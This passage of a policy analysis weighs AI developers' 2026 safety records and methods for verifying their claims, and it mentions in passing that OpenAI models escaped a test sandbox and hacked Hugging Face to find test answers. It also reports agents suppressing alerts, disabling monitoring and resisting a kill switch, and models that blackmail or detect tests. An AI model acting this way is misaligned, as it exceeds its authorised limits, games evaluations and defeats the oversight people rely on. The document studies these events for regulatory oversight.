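That is a reasonable suspicion, but she has not proved it. A company can sometimes raise a model's score a lot by letting it reason for longer. If Google did run further evaluations before the launch, it kept the commitment Gallagher quotes, which is to carry out evaluations but not necessarily to publish them. Running new evaluations would be a little odd if the old ones already applied, but a cautious company might do that.

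Google could settle the matter by showing a regulator its test reports. If they date from before 12 February and cover the version that users received, Google has at worst been slow to publish. If Google cannot produce such reports, the regulator should conclude that it broke its framework and then gave a misleading answer about it.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI is more serious legally, because California's SB 53 had just made developers' frameworks binding. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, hiding their abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed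 that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. On its reading, the framework requires these safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for extended periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

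The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told his followers that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher names two other outside critics who reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI may be right about what the framework's drafters intended, but it published its explanation alongside the model that made the explanation necessary. SB 53 would have let it amend the framework before the release. Because that would have been so easy, the episode looks more careless than calculated. This is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI asks regulators to rely on its framework.

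A company's staff can also get round a commitment without openly defying it, because they decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as writing that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a regulator should give a company little credit for a long series of models that its own staff judged to be below every threshold.

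### Has any authority acted?

No authority appears to have acted publicly on the claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so there may have been a private one. The regulator should treat the claim as unresolved, because officials may stay silent for many reasons, including a shortage of staff.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter. That July, OpenAI models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press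 accounts such as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mention neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They complained that the company had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI had the highest score of any company for its White House commitments, but a regulator could not have foreseen this failure from that score.

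OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is a fair point about the escape itself, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The allegation that matters most for an exemption is that OpenAI has not been open with investigators. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet decided who is right, and most companies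 facing a lawsuit hand over as little as their lawyers allow. But if the state proves its allegation, a regulator should take it more seriously than the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a regulator that grants an exemption will have fewer chances to find things out for itself and will need the company to answer its questions.

#### Credit for admitting failures

OpenAI deserves modest credit for disclosing its models' part in the attack. It deserves some because the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. It doesn't deserve more because Hugging Face had revealed the attack five days earlier, and investigators might soon have traced it to OpenAI.

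A later admission is better evidence because OpenAI made it when no outside victim was about to expose the problem. In October, the company reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bonta then cited the report in his lawsuit, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

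If a regulator only counts known incidents, a developer that looks for problems and reports them will seem worse than one that never looks. The regulator should therefore record how each incident came to light, and give much less weight to incidents the developer found and reported itself than to those someone else exposed.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers also held back models and paused work in 2026, even though this set them back somewhat. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It paused training again in September, after an agent got past several safeguards and failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of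 GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much these decisions cost. A two-week delay is short for a company that spends months on a model. Shelving a finished model probably cost more, although OpenAI could still sell the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release only a few weeks earlier.

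When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, it gave up sales to the general public but kept working with technology companies and banks, the sort of customers who can pay the most. Its decision on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models could cost it more. Regulators can judge that better once a competitor has released a stronger model and Anthropic has had to decide whether to keep waiting.

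These decisions are much better evidence than a high score for disclosure. They show that both companies can stop when they are worried enough, which some critics of voluntary commitments had doubted. But they don't show that a safety framework made them stop. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause by the time it held back its new models in November. A regulator who grants relief in return for a written commitment needs to know whether the company keeps such commitments. The best evidence would be a case in which a model crossed a published threshold and the company did what it had said it would.

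### Other reasons to hold back

A company may hold back a model for reasons that have little to do with its safety commitments. Those reasons don't have to be pure, but a regulator should ask whether they will still apply after it grants the exemption.

Fear of liability is an obvious possible motive for OpenAI. The state attorneys general sent their letter on 4 August, two weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause. California announced a formal investigation that month, according to the Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Any company in that position would want to look careful, and its lawyers would want to prevent another attack. If this is why OpenAI paused, a legislator who rewarded it with protection from lawsuits would remove its reason to behave well. Lighter paperwork would be a safer reward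 because the threat of a lawsuit would remain.

Security is a good reason to limit access to a model like Mythos, since criminals could use it to attack banks, hospitals, or Anthropic itself. A company that restricts a model for this reason is acting responsibly, but it might still be slow to act on a danger that does not threaten its own systems or customers, such as a model that gives a stranger useful advice about pathogens.

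Companies may also show restraint for the publicity, since announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell tells investors and future customers how powerful it is. OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 raised similar suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors, and show regulators and investors that it cared about safety after its models had hacked another company. The same expert allowed that OpenAI might also want to prevent a catastrophe. Companies often have several motives, and their own executives may not know which one was decisive.

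OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a more ordinary commercial reason, to protect its reputation with customers. Few businesses would want to buy an agent that goes beyond its instructions. This motive is fairly dependable, because it will last as long as customers care. But it would not protect the public from a model that obeys its users perfectly, including those who want to build a weapon.

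A developer also loses less by pausing when its competitors are slowing down too. After the summer's incidents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. OpenAI paused its training later that month. That pause is only weak evidence that OpenAI would pause if a competitor were racing ahead.

The most convincing sign of restraint would be a developer delaying a model before any accident or investigation, while customers were waiting, and without publicizing the delay. Outsiders would rarely hear of it, but the developer should be glad to show a regulator, in confidence, the test result that worried its staff, the date they decided to wait, and what the company lost by waiting.

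### How to read a record

These entries should raise a regulator's confidence:

- The company withheld a finished model because it crossed a threshold that the company had already published, and lost business as a result.
- It reported a failure that no law required it to report and that no outsider was about to reveal.
- It gave an outside tester access when it had no duty to, and delayed a release to fix what the tester found.
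- It kept a definite commitment after a competitor had released a stronger model.

These should lower it:

- The company released a model that was over its own limit and explained the exception afterwards.
- It discovered that its framework was ambiguous only when a release depended on the answer.
- It missed a deadline for something cheap, such as publishing a document.
- It claims to have run safety tests but cannot produce dated reports of them.
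- It answered an investigator's specific questions with material that was already public.

And these should change very little by themselves:

- a high score for disclosure;
- promises that never applied to the company's products;
- a clean record under a framework too vague to break;
- a series of models that all fell below the company's thresholds, if only its own staff did the testing;
- an accusation by a campaign group or in a lawsuit, until someone has checked the documents;
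- a pause that began during an investigation, until the investigation is over and the regulator can see whether the company is still as careful.

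## Verifying what can be verified

Most of the evidence needed to settle a dispute about a developer's record is on the developer's own servers. A regulator can read what the company publishes, question it under threat of a fine, and listen to its employees. It can also rely on outsiders who test the company's models, audit its procedures or work in its offices. Engineers are developing hardware that might one day prove that a company ran a particular test on a particular model. Each of these methods can confirm some facts, but often not the ones for which the company wants credit.

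Suppose a developer says it tested its new model in June and found that the model would not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. How much of this could a regulator confirm?

### Published documents

An official who compares a large developer's risk summary under SB 53 with its framework may find that a promised test is missing or that two statements contradict each other. If everything matches, the official knows only that the company's documents are consistent. A company that wanted to comply in form only could publish eighty pages about its methods and describe an unfavorable result in one vague sentence.

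METR's researchers compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider could hardly have worked that out from the public report.

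Publication is still worth requiring because it creates a dated, written record of the company's claim. The regulator can compare that claim with what it later learns by other means, and SB 53's ban on false statements gives the company some reason to be careful.

### Questions with a penalty for false answers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand any documents or other information it needs to check whether a provider of general-purpose models is complying, including information the provider has not published. Each request must set a deadline and warn of the fines. A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles.

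The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. The Mondaq briefing dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is perhaps more reliable, because his firm represents AI providers in Europe and dealt with the regulator directly.

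One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

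Questions like these are useful for establishing facts the company already knows. The regulator can ask the developer in the example which days it ran the biological test, which model version it used, who did the work, and what the highest score was. It is much easier to prove that one of these answers is false than to prove that a summary is misleading.

The fine deters lying only if the company expects to get caught. Suppose the maximum fine for a company is €600 million. If its executives think a lie has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected cost is €30 million, and delaying a profitable model for three months could easily cost more. The Commission can make detection more likely by running its own evaluation of the model, which Article 92 allows when the information it has received is insufficient.

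A company can also answer at length without telling the regulator anything new, as California alleges OpenAI did when it replied to subpoenas largely with public material. Officials can make this harder by asking for documents by name. They can do little to make answers about the future reliable. A company that says it will hold back a dangerous model may be describing its plans truthfully, but those plans could change within a year.

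### Protected whistleblowers

An employee can tell a regulator which document to ask for. If the developer ran its biological test three times and reported only the best result, the person who ran it probably knows. Employees may also have heard what executives said when a threshold became inconvenient, so they are one of the few sources of evidence about motive. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, and the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

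Employees' reports can be wrong or incomplete. An engineer may know one test well but misunderstand how managers used it, and a dismissed employee may have a grudge. Many employees own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to stay quiet. A regulator should treat a report as a lead and ask for the records that would confirm it.

A company can set up an anonymous hotline and still frighten people out of using it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and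 worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes this account.

Either side may be right, since a developer has good reasons to guard its data but could also use the same rules to punish an awkward disclosure. Whichever side is right, staff who believe Balesni will talk less. A law that protects reports to the authorities may not protect conversations with a private evaluator, so a regulator that plans to rely on evaluators should make protecting those conversations a condition of any exemption.

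### Outside tests of the model

Outside testers can check what a model can do instead of relying on the company's claims. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams examined areas such as long independent tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking.

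Such tests are best at proving that a model can do something. If testers get the model to produce a workable plan for growing a pathogen, the company cannot reasonably keep claiming that the model is harmless. If they fail, they may have had too little time or used the wrong prompts. The developer in the example needs to show that its model can't help a novice, which is harder to confirm.

If a model behaves safely in every one of 3,000 independent trials, regulators can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This may be reassuring for an attack that few people attempt, but it is less so for a model that answers 100 million questions a day, because a rate just under 0.1% would still allow almost 100,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the trials.

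A company could technically meet a testing requirement by giving outsiders three days with the model just before launch, or by giving them a different version from the one it sells. Even an honest test just before launch may come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that examining the final model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

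#### The argument that behavioural tests cannot be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to testing in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that recent laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and has limited power to cause a catastrophe. But a behavioural test records only what the model does during the test. A model that hides a trait during every test will produce the same results as one without the trait, and more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them.

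Some models can apparently tell when they are being tested, which makes this worry a realistic one. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and distinguished test settings from real use. They also describe an experiment in which researchers read a reasoning model's internal signals and found that its inclination to refuse a request fell sharply partway through its reasoning, a change that someone who saw only the answer would have missed.

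The paper calls an assurance "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not really support the claim. It compares 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks with the access evaluators normally have, and rates SB 53 among those with the widest gap. Its account of SB 53 is a little harsh, since it counts civil penalties among the powers California dropped along with SB 1047, but SB 53 has civil penalties too. The paper also acknowledges that its ratings involve judgement and that it checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. These weaknesses affect the survey more than the main argument, which would hold even if every law were better than the paper rates it.

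Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower matters, such as bias or whether a model has a particular ability. Defenders of testing think it can support broader conclusions. They point out that regulators also rely on probabilities when approving aircraft and medical devices, and that a carefully argued safety case can combine many imperfect tests. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Their reply seems right about hidden objectives, because a model that has one might behave better when it is being tested, which an aircraft never does.

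The best reply comes from AI control researchers. They would assume the model might be hostile and design monitors and restrictions to contain it anyway. A regulator would then need to know only whether the safeguards work, and could find out by having a skilled team try to get past them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that whether the safeguards work is a different question from the one in many laws, which is about the model itself, and that regulators should pursue both.

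A regulator could ask whether a developer's safeguards would stop a model from doing harm, because control researchers can answer that question and the public cares about harm, not the model's hidden objectives. However, a red team can only show that safeguards stop attackers as clever as itself, and a future model may be cleverer. Safeguards also fail for ordinary reasons. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Containment inside the company also doesn't restrict a stolen copy of the model.

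When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the regulator should accept clean test results as decent evidence that a model lacks the specific ability tested, provided the testers had enough time and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. It should not accept them as proof that the model has no hidden objectives, and it should avoid exemption conditions that depend on such proof.

### Audits of internal controls

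An auditor looks mainly at how the company works. In the example, the auditor would check whether a procedure for biological tests existed in June, whether staff followed it, who signed off the result, and whether anyone could have changed the threshold without approval. All of this concerns the past or present, and the company should have records of it. An audit can reveal that staff skipped the test, but usually not that the test was too easy.

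California has started to regulate who may do this work. Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in the state without registering with the California Government Operations Agency. A briefing on Mondaq sets out the main rules on independence:

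- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

The auditor must also describe the limitations of the audit, report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and keep its records for at least ten years. Licensed accountants already count as meeting some of these requirements.

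The developer will presumably pay the auditor. California's rules cover conflicts of interest in some detail, but they appear to leave the choice of auditor and the fee to the two parties. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer but earns 60% of its income from it may still be reluctant to lose the account. IVOs, the higher tier of auditor created by SB 813, will at least have to report funding sources that bear on their independence. A regulator could address the problem more directly by charging every developer that wants relief a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

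A company could pass an audit by setting itself low standards and meeting them. It might also reuse an earlier audit, because SB 813 tells the state to accept earlier audits where the requirements are substantially similar. This sensibly avoids duplication, but a certificate for good general management may show little about biological testing, so the state should check what the earlier audit left out.

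Audits remain voluntary in California, but SB 315 in Illinois will require one every year from 2028. Annual audits would make it harder for developers to schedule an audit for when they look best, and auditors could check whether developers had fixed the problems found the year before. But a company can release several models between audits, so annual audits are a poor way to catch broken commitments in time.

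#### California's plans for more

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moves the state's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The state must also open the register of auditors in 2027, though the Mondaq briefing gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

The order gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor's office recommendations, developed with national experts, on four possible measures. Two were placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having IVOs independently verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The other two were wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model, and a "kill switch" whose operation the government had verified.

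The second measure would do the most to fill the gap in SB 53, since a developer's published summary would then come with someone else's opinion of it. The kill switch might let someone stop a model after the developer turned out to be wrong, but it would not help anyone decide whether to believe the developer.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research gives three main reasons for wanting evaluators embedded. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before any release. Second, many risks depend on how the company monitors and restricts the model as much as on the model itself. Third, models can detect when they are being tested, so evaluators need to see more than the models' test answers.

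In the example, an embedded evaluator could read the June test logs, ask the engineer why the team dropped a difficult question, and rerun the test on the same version of the model. If executives later argued about whether a new model had crossed the threshold, the evaluator might hear about it at the time. Embedding an evaluator gives an outsider a better view of the company's conduct than any other method does, and it might also reveal some of the company's motives.

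In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same.

#### What Anthropic has done

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks,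 incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

This comes close to what Amodei promised, at least for one evaluator. Anthropic's arrangements with others are more limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

Redactions could still make METR's work much less useful. In an earlier project, which Anthropic describes as separate from the pledge, METR studied the company's internal data for about eleven weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic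 co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would help other developers speed up too.

That is a reasonable argument against telling the public, but it doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep information confidential. A state that grants relief because of an evaluator's report should insist on reading the whole report.

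#### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring as well.
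- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are capable organisations, and no law required OpenAI to give them access. But the arrangements do not give them the access that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI both intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

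Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

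OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI may well give assessors more access, and six weeks is a sensible length for a first attempt. For now, though, a regulator should record Altman's pledge of "employee-like" access as unfulfilled. The term is imprecise, but there is little room for dispute when one of the chosen evaluators writes that it does not have such access.

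#### How independent are the evaluators?

The two companies chose their own evaluators, and either could presumably end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has only authority that Anthropic could revoke, and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that an accountant in that position would probably have to decline the job.

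This objection is fair about METR's limited authority, which is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison because a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot send its supervisors away. The objection is less convincing about METR's willingness to criticise. Seven weeks later, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market launch, METR published its finding that the company's public report had understated the acceleration.

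METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves very small teams with an enormous amount to read. When two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledged this limitation in their own report.)

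A developer could make embedded evaluation a formality by picking a friendly team, giving it a narrow question and limiting whom it can talk to. A regulator can guard against this by choosing or approving the team, and by requiring the developer to report every refusal of access, with reasons, within a few days.

### Proof that a test took place

Even an embedded evaluator may have to trust that the model being tested is the one the company sells. In principle, hardware could let the evaluator check. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner interfere, and signs a record of what it ran. The record can include a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes, so matching hashes show that the tested model and the model on sale are the same.

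Cryptographers can also produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that a calculation gave a certain result. For very large models, producing one takes far more computing power than the calculation itself.

Seth and Sankarapu have designed a trial that uses sealed hardware to go beyond ordinary behavioural tests. The developer makes a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making a biological weapon. Besides refusal rates, it supplies three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

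- a linear probe, which is a simple statistical tool that reads the model's internal signals and predicts whether a request is one that it should refuse;
- a patching experiment, which identifies the parts of the model that produce the refusal by showing that refusals drop when researchers disable them;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier repeats all three inside the sealed hardware, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model. An independent body sets the minimum scores in advance, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if the evidence falls short of those scores.

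Tools of this kind look promising, but if deception is rare, most of their alarms will be false. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch almost all of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

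These checks have two larger problems. First, sealed hardware can currently run some of them on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set on models with 405 billion or more, so it probably can't fully check the most capable ones. Second, a signed record confirms that someone ran a test, but not that the test was good, so a developer could run a weak test on the right model and still get a valid record. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could also train the model to pass the probe's check. They hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make this harder, and suggest that if the trial fails, governments should demand less ambitious claims from developers.

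### Matching methods to claims

None of these methods can confirm that a developer will hold back a dangerous model next year, because there is nothing yet to inspect. But the methods with more access can reveal a broken promise sooner. A regulator that relies on published summaries may learn of it months after the model's release, while a regulator with an embedded evaluator might learn of it beforehand, if the evaluator is free to report it.

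| Method | What the company has done or its model can do | What the company will do | Why it made the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Only that the company made the claim | Cannot confirm | Cannot confirm |
| Compelled answers | Facts the company knows, if it fears getting caught in a lie | Cannot confirm | Some evidence, from internal documents |
| Protected whistleblowers | What the employee saw, once records support it | Cannot confirm, though they may give a warning | Some evidence |
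| Outside model tests | That a model can do something; much weaker on what it cannot do | Cannot confirm | Cannot confirm |
| Audits of internal controls | That procedures exist and staff followed them | Cannot confirm | Cannot confirm |
| Embedded evaluators | The widest range of facts, within the access they get | Cannot confirm, though they may see the decision as it happens | Some evidence |
| Hardware-based proof | That a stated test ran on a stated model | Cannot confirm | Cannot confirm |

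## Working out the weight: a calculation

A regulator who grants an exemption is relying on a probability, because no check can confirm what a developer will do next year. Writing the probability down makes it easier to see what should change it. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires some idea of when to believe a company that has something to gain, a question economists have studied for decades.

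### When talk is worth something

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate this in *Cheap Talk* with a company, Rayco, that is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. One job needs high ability, and the other would bore an able person. If Sally will be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her how able she is. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she will want that job whatever her ability. She will then claim to be able either way, so Rayco will learn nothing from her answer.

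A developer that asks for an exemption is like Sally in the second case, because it wants the regulator to believe its promise whether or not it would keep it. A developer that says it has nobody with the security clearance to test for nuclear risks, and asks the government for help, is more like Sally in the first case, because it would gain very little by pretending.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines what happens when a speaker wants to mislead a listener only a little. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. The developer fears accidents too, but would like the regulator to believe the risk is 10 points lower than it is. The regulator can't trust an exact score, because the developer would understate it. It may be able to trust a choice between "low" and "high", if both sides understand "low" to mean anything up to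 70 (35 on average) and "high" to mean anything above that (85 on average). A developer whose model scores 75 would like the regulator to believe 65. Saying "high" misses that target by 20 points and saying "low" misses it by 30, so the developer does best by telling the truth. If the developer wanted to shift the regulator's belief by 25 points or more, the regulator could learn nothing even from these two words.

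So a rough statement about risk may be more believable than an exact one, although a promise still has to be definite.

A law can also penalize lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale from cheap talk to information that people can withhold but not falsify. SB 53's ban on false safety statements moves developers' statements about their tests some way from cheap talk toward the other end, but it moves their promises much less.

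### Signals that cost more to fake

When a developer's word isn't enough, the regulator can look for a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education, while the more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

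Education would not have worked as a signal if it had cost every worker the same, because they would all have made the same choice. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a signal that is equally expensive for every developer.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) argues that a rigorous legal memorandum used to be evidence of competence because a weak lawyer would have struggled to produce one, but AI can now write a persuasive memorandum for anyone at almost no cost. A long safety framework may lose its value as evidence in the same way. According to the paper, commitments to pay if things go wrong still work as signals. For example, a developer could agree to pay $100 million if an arbitrator finds that it broke its safety promise, which would deter only a company that expects to break its promise.

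Access for auditors also passes Spence's test fairly well. Every developer has to spend staff time on it, but one that plans to break its promise has more to fear from what an auditor might see. A regulator that makes access a condition of relief, and lets developers decide whether to apply, is using what economists call screening, much as alternative service screened draft objectors.

### Step 1: how far should confidence move?

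Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. This example applies it to 200 imaginary developers. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Half of the developers are keepers, which would keep their promise under commercial pressure, and half are breakers, which would not.

If 95 of the 100 keepers and 90 of the 100 breakers sign a safety commitment, 95 of the 185 signatories are keepers. A regulator who knew nothing else about a signatory should be 51% confident that it is a keeper, up from 50% before it signed.

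If the regulator accepts signatures only from developers that also give auditors access, perhaps 85 keepers and 30 breakers will agree. The regulator's confidence that a company accepting these terms is a keeper should then be 85 out of 115, or 74%. If the regulator requires embedded evaluators instead, and 80 keepers and 10 breakers accept, its confidence should be 80 out of 90, or 89%.

The general rule uses odds:

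> odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of keepers that accept ÷ share of breakers that accept)

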